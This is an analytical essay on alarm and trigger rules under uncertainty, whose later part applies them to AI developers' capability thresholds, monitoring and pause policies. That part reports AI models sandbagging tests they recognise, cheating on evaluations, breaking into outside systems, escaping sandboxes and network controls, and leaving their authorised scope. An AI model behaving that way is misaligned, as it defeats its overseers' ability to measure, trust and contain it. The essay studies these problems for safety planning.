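The least favourable change is usually the smallest one in the set, so a planner who includes tiny shifts gets an alarm designed for them. Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated this with shifts from 0.1 to 3 and false alarms 1,000 readings apart. They compared the robust alarm, designed for 0.1, with the best possible alarm for each shift and with an alarm that estimates the shift's size from the readings. The column for an alarm designed for 0.6 comes from a separate calculation with the same false-alarm rate.

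| True shift | Best possible delay | Designed for 0.1 | Designed for 0.6 | Estimates the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 242.7 | 242.7 | about 350 | 496 |
| 0.2 | 111.5 | 116.8 | about 148 | 184 |
| 0.4 | 43.2 | 55.6 | about 46 | 57.2 |
| 0.6 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | about 11 | 12.35 |

The robust alarm takes twice as long as necessary to detect a shift of 1. If only shifts of 0.6 or more could bring the system to its failure threshold, the extra delay has no benefit, because it comes from guarding against harmless smaller shifts. The planner should set the lower end of the range at the smallest shift that could bring the system to that threshold, rather than the smallest conceivable shift.

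Unnikrishnan and colleagues also derive a limit on this cost. As false alarms become very rare, the robust alarm's delay is longer than the best possible one by a factor of at most

θ² ÷ (d × (2θ − d)).

For a true shift of 1, the factor is 1.19 if the planner designs for 0.6 and 5.3 if the planner designs for 0.1.

Small shifts may still deserve attention if they do harm for a long time before anyone notices. Suppose the harm per reading of delay is proportional to the shift. Multiplying the shifts in the table by the delays then gives a highest harm of 24 for the robust alarm, designed for 0.1, and 35 for the one designed for 0.6, so the robust alarm is better after all. If harm grows with the square of the shift, as flood damage might, the figures are 21.5 and 11, and the alarm designed for 0.6 is better. Lorden's criterion measures delay only in readings, so a week's delay in noticing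 a trivial change counts as much as a week's delay in noticing a disaster.

### A light that may be wired backwards

A CUSUM planner sets the whole rule in advance. An official who decides afresh after each report can face a stranger problem, because a report can leave the official less certain than before, whatever it contains.

Suppose a hazard has a probability of exactly 0.5. A warning light should be on when the hazard is present and off when it is absent, but someone may have wired it backwards. The wiring is independent of the hazard, and the probability q that it is correct lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The light is on if the hazard is present and the wiring is correct, or if the hazard is absent and the wiring is reversed. The probability that the light is on is therefore 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is.

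By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the hazard is q if the light is on and 1 − q if it is off. The official knew before looking that the probability was 0.5, but afterwards knows only that it is between 0.1 and 0.9, whether the light is on or off.

Statisticians call this *dilation*. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that it conflicts with the familiar result that, for planners with exact probabilities, free information is always worth having before a final decision.

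Now suppose that escalating costs 6 and that a hazard costs 10 if nobody has escalated. Before looking, waiting has an expected cost of 5, so the official waits. After looking, waiting could have an expected cost of up to 9, so the official, following the worst-case rule, escalates at a cost of 6. The official can foresee this, so would pay up to 1 to avoid looking at the light.

| Rule fixed in advance | Expected cost | Highest expected cost |
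|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 5 | 5 |
| Always escalate | 6 | 6 |
| Escalate if the light is on | 8 − 5q | 7.5 |
| Escalate if the light is off | 3 + 5q | 7.5 |

An official who chooses a rule before seeing the light does best to ignore it. One who reconsiders after seeing it always escalates, and the resulting loss is 1 higher for every value of q. This official mistakenly fears correct wiring when the light is on and reversed wiring when it is off. Either fear is reasonable alone, but no single value of q justifies both.

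Watching the light for longer doesn't help. Even if the hazard came and went independently many times, the light would be on half the time however it was wired. The official needs to see what the light does in a known case, such as a drill. Knowing the wiring then lets the official escalate only when the hazard is present, which reduces the expected cost to 3. An agency that doesn't know its alarm's error rate may learn more from one test of the alarm than from years of readings.

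Some statisticians would have the official update differently. According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), a set of probabilities can be updated in several ways, and the choice of method determines whether the range widens or narrows. One alternative keeps only the values of q that made the report most likely, but it changes nothing here because every value of q made the report equally likely.

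### Enlarging the set of beliefs

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, look for conditions under which a worst-case planner never has this conflict. They call a planner *dynamically consistent* if, whenever one plan will look at least as good as another after every possible report, it also looks at least as good now. The official with the light is not dynamically consistent, because escalating looks better after either report but worse beforehand.

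A planner who uses the worst-case rule over a set of probability distributions is consistent if and only if the set is *rectangular* and the planner updates each distribution in it by Bayes' theorem. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by taking the probabilities of the next report from one member and the beliefs that follow each report from other members.

The set in the example isn't rectangular. A rectangular set would also have to contain the combination in which the hazard has a probability of 0.9 whether the light is on or off, which makes its overall probability 0.9. Other combinations bring the overall probability down to 0.1. With the enlarged set, the official escalates from the start and has no reason to avoid the light.

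To achieve this consistency, the official disregards the hazard's known probability of 0.5 and acts as though it could be 0.9, accepting a loss of 6 instead of 5. The first decision no longer conflicts with the later one because it is now equally cautious.

Epstein and Schneider show the same drawback with Daniel Ellsberg's urn puzzle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on "blue or green", which has a known two-thirds probability of winning, to a bet on "red or green", whose probability they don't know. Suppose the players will first learn whether the ball is green, and believe that the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. Under the smallest rectangular set that contains these beliefs, the first bet has a value of only 4/9 and the second has a value of 1/2, so the preference reverses. Epstein and Schneider accept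 that consistency is a problem in this case.

They defend it elsewhere by distinguishing the models a planner considers possible from the set the planner uses to make choices, which can be larger because it also reflects the planner's reasoning about later decisions. They find this natural when the uncertainty is about what will happen next, as in many financial and economic models. That seems reasonable for a price or a river level, but less so for a sensor whose wiring doesn't change.

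Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If an agency adds a gauge, or receives one report before another, it may need a different set even though the hazard hasn't changed. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) identify another drawback in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*. They prove that, under standard assumptions, planners who value each plan step by step must have the same aversion to uncertainty however well or badly off they are. An agency planning this way could not become more averse to uncertainty as its reserves ran low.

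### Deciding when to stop waiting

Many triggers are stopping problems, in which the agency watches and waits, then acts once. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives an example in which the worst-case rule leads to different decisions depending on when the planner applies it.

Suppose a quantity moves up or down twice, and the planner can stop at any time. The chance of an upward move is the same both times, either 1/3 or 2/3, and nobody knows which. Stopping at the start yields 2.5. Stopping after the first move yields 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down. Waiting until the end yields 6 if the two moves differ and nothing if they are the same.

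The two moves differ with probability 4/9 under either model, so waiting until the end is worth 6 × 4/9, or about 2.67. A planner deciding in advance should therefore wait. But if the first move is up, the chance of another upward move could be 2/3, which would make waiting worth only 2. Stopping is worth 3, so a planner who applies the worst-case rule again will stop.

| Planner | What happens | Lowest expected payoff, judged at the start |
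|---|---|---|
| Commits to a plan | Waits until the end | 2.67 |
| Foresees the change of mind | Stops immediately | 2.5 |
| Doesn't foresee it | Waits, then stops if the first move is up | 2.33 |

The planner who doesn't foresee the change of mind does worst and would have done better by stopping immediately. As with the light, the planner fears a high chance of an upward move after one outcome and a low chance after the other.

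Riedel's *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (2009) develops a general theory for sets of beliefs that avoid this problem by satisfying a condition equivalent to Epstein and Schneider's. In the example, the chance of an upward move would have to be free to change between the two moves. The planner can then work backwards from the last date, comparing the payoff from stopping with the worst-case value of waiting, and stop as soon as waiting is worth no more than stopping. The result is the same as for a planner who believes a single worst-case distribution, which depends on the payoffs.

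Riedel's 2007 paper illustrates this with a driver who wants to park as close as possible to a ship and can't see which spaces ahead are free. The driver should act as though the lowest possible share of spaces were free. If that share is 1 in 100, the driver should take the first free space within 68 spaces of the ship. If the driver knew that 1 in 10 were free, the distance would be 6 spaces.

A driver who thinks the share of free spaces is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 therefore starts looking 68 spaces away. If it is really 1 in 10, the driver parks about 59 spaces from the ship on average. The driver is perfectly consistent, but learns nothing from passing hundreds of spaces on the way, a tenth of them free, because the range of beliefs in this example never changes.

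Consistency doesn't always rule out learning. Epstein and Schneider allow the range for the next step to depend on everything observed so far, so the driver's range could narrow as more spaces go by. But the planner has to specify beforehand how each observation will change the range, and the theory doesn't determine how it should. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time Consistency* takes up a related problem, in which a planner incurs a loss for every moment spent watching a noisy signal and uses the worst-case rule to choose when to stop and what to do.

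### Committing to the rule

An agency can also keep its original beliefs and commit to the plan that was best at the start. It then ignores the badly understood light, at an expected cost of 5, and in Riedel's example it waits until the end. Free information can't harm an agency that commits this way, because the agency can always choose a rule that ignores it. The CUSUM is such a commitment, since the designer chooses the limit once and the operator only adds up the readings.

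The agency gives up the freedom to act on its current assessment. When the light comes on, an official must be willing to wait even though the probability of the hazard could be 0.9. If the hazard then strikes, few people will accept the defense that waiting was the best rule on average before anyone looked.

Commitment can also be too rigid if something happens that the agency didn't plan for. The agency can reduce this problem by listing in advance the kinds of evidence that would justify revising the rule. For example, it should revise the rule if a test shows how the light is wired, but not just because the light comes on.

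Before a report arrives, officials can also write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would escalate in every case, the report can't be their reason for escalating. They should either escalate now or work out why the report would change their minds.

### Regret while waiting

The light would not change the decision of a planner who uses minimax regret and doesn't randomise. After either report, the hazard's probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The maximum regret is 9 − 6 = 3 for waiting and 6 − 1 = 5 for escalating, so this planner keeps waiting, as the best advance plan requires.

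Hayashi (2009), in *Stopping with anticipated regret*, identifies two reasons why a planner who minimises regret may change course while waiting. New information can arrive, as with the worst-case rule, and options can disappear, which is a problem particular to regret. If an agency passes up the chance to act today and then measures regret only against the options that remain, its ranking of them can change even if it has learned nothing, as with the permanent protective measure in the earlier alarm example.

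In Hayashi's solution, the planner predicts what each later self will do and chooses the best response, like the planner who stops immediately in Riedel's example. This gives up the plan that would have been best if the planner could commit to it. The planner also can't generally use the standard method of working backwards, although Hayashi finds a fairly simple formula that replaces it.

Wider uncertainty can also lead a regret planner to wait, which is the opposite of its effect under the worst-case rule. Suppose, with the same costs as before, that the probability of the hazard is between 0.55 and 0.7. Waiting costs up to 7, so the worst-case planner escalates. The highest regret is 1 for waiting and 0.5 for escalating, so the regret planner escalates too. If the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.7, the worst-case planner still escalates, because waiting still costs up to 7. But the highest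 regret from escalating rises to 6 − 2 = 4, while the highest regret from waiting is still 1, so the regret planner now waits.

This agrees with Hayashi's finding that less certain beliefs can lead a regret-minimising planner to continue for longer. But when the cost of escalating is known, a wider range of beliefs never makes a worst-case planner switch from escalating to waiting. Two agencies that watch the same signal and become equally unsure what it means could therefore move their triggers in opposite directions if one minimises regret and the other plans for the worst case.

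## Capability thresholds in the safety policies of AI developers

Some AI developers have published safety policies that work much like drought and flood triggers. A policy describes a dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the developer tests new models for it. If a model reaches that level, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before release, and sometimes before continuing development. The test results are the signpost, and the failure threshold is the capability at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough. The lead time is the time the developer needs to build better ones.

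Capability thresholds are much less exact than a water level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The document gives no test score that would meet this definition, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many".

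### What the developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with a Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind has a similar system, with alerts at what it calls Critical Capability Levels, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026).

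Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have a comparable rule. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes any promise to delay depend on competitors:

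| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
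| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else, such as a close race with a careless competitor | No promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic justifies its exception by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This reasoning is sound for any company whose pause wouldn't slow the others. But when several companies' policies contain such an exception, one careless release can loosen all of those policies.

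In the first two rows, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, who have reasons to keep that information secret. Mengesha still describes all three companies' policies as firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment without the required safeguards. That description no longer fits Anthropic.

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

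A signpost based on the rate of progress may give little warning. If Anthropic took six months to confirm that progress had doubled, models would have made a year's progress at the old rate in that time. The policy also counts acceleration that the company expects, which would give earlier warning but relies on a forecast.

The July revision also specifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down enough to keep overall progress constant. For example, if the tools double the pace and a chip shortage halves it, the signpost shows nothing unusual, but progress could double almost immediately once the shortage ends. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

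### When a developer can't rule out a capability

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI had also strengthened safeguards without waiting for proof of capability when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

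This is a worst-case rule applied to whatever the tests leave open. If y is the test result and T the dangerous level of capability, the rule is:

escalate if the highest capability consistent with y is at least T.

The margin allows for error in the capability test. If the dangerous level is 80 on some scale and the test may understate a model's capability by up to 15 points, the developer escalates at a score of 65.

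Unlike the worst-case planner who ignored an imperfect alarm, a developer who follows this rule uses the tests, because it treats some results as proof of safety. Such a result lets the developer avoid unnecessary safeguards without making the worst possible outcome any worse. But few real tests can prove that a capability is absent. A model that fails a test may later succeed with better tools, more attempts or more skilful instructions. In practice, "ruled out" therefore means "unlikely enough", and somebody has to decide how unlikely that is.

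Whether a developer escalates should depend on how much would be lost by escalating. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that its model is dangerous, and uses a test that detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. After a negative result, the probability is about 2.4 per cent. If a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000 units and safeguards that prevent it cause a loss of 4, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 0.4 per cent. If only a halt that causes a loss of 200 would prevent the harm, the halt is worthwhile above 20 per cent. At 2.4 per cent, the safeguards are therefore justified but the halt is not, yet a strict worst-case planner would accept either loss because danger remains possible.

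The rule's main benefit is that stricter controls start sooner. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and by acting on doubt it had stricter controls in place 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. The rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because it can no longer carry on as before after an inconclusive one.

Even so, the warning came late for a threshold that requires safeguards during development. Astra already existed, and some of the work on it did not meet the new controls. OpenAI had prepared earlier in biology, publishing its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold. A trigger for protecting the training process needs a signpost that developers can observe before training, such as a forecast from earlier models.

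OpenAI also uses the worst-case rule on a much shorter timescale. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitors that page staff when a model seems to have violated a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A worst-case rule is easier to defend here because a pause usually does little harm and can be reversed, and investigators can soon learn more. However, the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

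### When the tests stop ruling anything out

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score puts no upper limit on a model's capability, so it can't rule out danger in this model or in any later one that matches it. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the answers during training. If it did, the score isn't good evidence of a minimum capability either.

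The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones during the test. In sessions led by experts, the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These successes are much stronger evidence than a score, because a working attack proves that a capability exists, while a failed attempt can't rule it out. Deciding that a browser and an operating system, together with the test results, amount to "many" critical systems still requires judgement.

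Once every new model triggers the rule, it no longer helps a developer distinguish between models. The safeguards become permanent, which may be acceptable if the burden is manageable. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. A permanent halt would be much harder to sustain, and a company whose rule required one would face pressure to redefine the threshold.

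OpenAI's framework also has no level above Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that rating on 1 September and released it with stronger protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that two months later the company gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. So a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't prevent release.

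OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it discusses in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Once all models are capable enough to be dangerous, decisions depend more on how they behave, which is harder to measure than capability, and on how well the developer can contain them.

### Signals that the model can influence

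AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which is a source of error that river gauges don't have. Anthropic won't guarantee that it can keep showing that its models are safe from sabotage, because the models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Suppose three models have true capabilities of 50, 65 and 90, and the dangerous level is 80. Only the strongest model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, so the scores are 50, 65 and 60. Any trigger low enough to catch the dangerous model also catches the harmless one that scored 65. A developer that allowed for 30 points of concealment would lower the trigger from 80 to 50 and escalate for all three. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the strongest model underperforms every time, and the error grows with the capability the developer is trying to measure.

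Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

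The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. A trigger at 40 hours would have fired under two of the three scoring methods. It isn't obvious which method a safety policy should use. A model that cheats can't be relied on to do the task honestly, but finding a way around the rules may itself be the dangerous skill. METR did not consider these figures robust, and a developer could not responsibly choose one after seeing whether it would set off the trigger.

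Tests of behaviour are also ambiguous because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built tests to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning more likely to act as intended. That may well be right, but Astra could also have scored zero because it recognised the tests.

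A developer can learn how far to trust a capability test by trying it on a case with a known answer. For example, it could train a model to hide a particular skill and check whether its testers find it. If they miss the skill, the developer should widen its safety margin or stop treating a negative result as reassuring. Anthropic says it plans a similar check, using adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods.

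### Signals that the developer can influence

Developers choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and interpret the results. They also lose money if a model's release is delayed. A developer can underestimate a model's abilities without being dishonest, by giving the testers too little time. Results can also be biased upward, since a high rating may help advertise a product meant for security specialists.

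AI developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised how it defines or applies its capability thresholds in April, May and July 2026, changing the one for automated research twice. It published each revision, and the revisions may have been improvements, but this is hard to judge from outside. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model reaching its original threshold for copying itself and surviving without human help would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The original threshold may have been likely to cause a false alarm, or the company may have become less cautious as its models approached it.

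Outside testers only partly solve the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publication. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment. It must also obtain a review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review.

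### Mengesha's proposal

Mengesha thinks these policies concentrate too much on preventing harm and not enough on what happens when prevention fails. He recommends using Robust Decision Making to test possible responses. He argues that a current policy may control one company's releases well, yet have no planned response if a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or if a model escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself.

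His main recommendations about triggers are that developers use some signposts from outside their own companies, including measures of harm to society, and that they publish the reasoning that leads from a signal to an action, so that others can prepare. A public authority would keep a *Scenario Response Registry*, in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those that failed to act when a declared trigger was reached could forfeit a bond.

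According to Mengesha, false positives damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. He argues that the risk of making either error leads organisations to prefer vague commitments that they can interpret later. The bond is meant to counter that preference but could also strengthen it, because a company with money at stake has good reason to declare a trigger that is hard to reach or to verify.

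Outside signposts are harder for a model or its developer to manipulate, but many fail the timeliness test that Dutch planners apply to flood signals. For example, a rise in successful cyberattacks may appear only after a dangerous model is in use. Outside signposts are therefore probably more useful for showing that a threshold was too high than for giving the first warning.

The paper is a proposal and does not simulate futures, compare criteria or compute a trigger value. Doing so would be harder than it was for the Colorado River, where planners had an established model of the reservoirs and long records of streamflow, because nobody has a comparable model of how AI capabilities lead to harm. An analyst could still use rough scenarios to look for gaps in a policy, but the percentage of futures in which the policy succeeded would mean very little.

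### Fixed triggers or judgement

Anthropic's early policy was closer to a fixed trigger. It included a sixfold buffer between the models being tested and the dangerous level, measured in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the current policy's example, the buffer lasts about ten months. If it grows 81-fold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the buffer lasts about five months. A company could compare either figure with the time it needs to build safeguards.

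The company dropped the buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also found that tests specified in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. These are reasonable objections to a particular number, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company has left enough time. They have to trust its assurance that a model is far enough from the threshold.

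Recent events give some support for relying on judgement, since several of the most costly delays of 2026 did not come from a capability threshold. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In September, a model in training got around the company's network controls and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay, as its chief executive explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

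A rule limited to tested capabilities might have missed all three reasons for delay. But nobody outside the companies knows how many similar situations led to no delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so developers face strong pressure to judge a risk acceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

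A regulator could exercise judgement without losing sales. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. A regulator would still depend on the developers for much of its evidence, and it could be slow or come under their influence. A common rule would also deal with the competitor exceptions. Mengesha cites climate-game experiments in which players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was. These results favour a definite shared limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

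In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind, and the company developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Development would stop at each limit until the developer showed that it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models, whereas an ordinary trigger lets development continue until a test shows danger.

The proposed measure is *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a stronger model. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it could give the early warning that OpenAI lacked with Astra. A model also has less opportunity to manipulate its loss than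 its results on a test of behaviour.

But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A developer that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable in this stage without changing the loss. Kaplan accepts that a complete system would have to mitigate the drawbacks of loss. Developers would need at least one more signpost for the second stage, probably a capability test, which would have the same weaknesses as existing tests.
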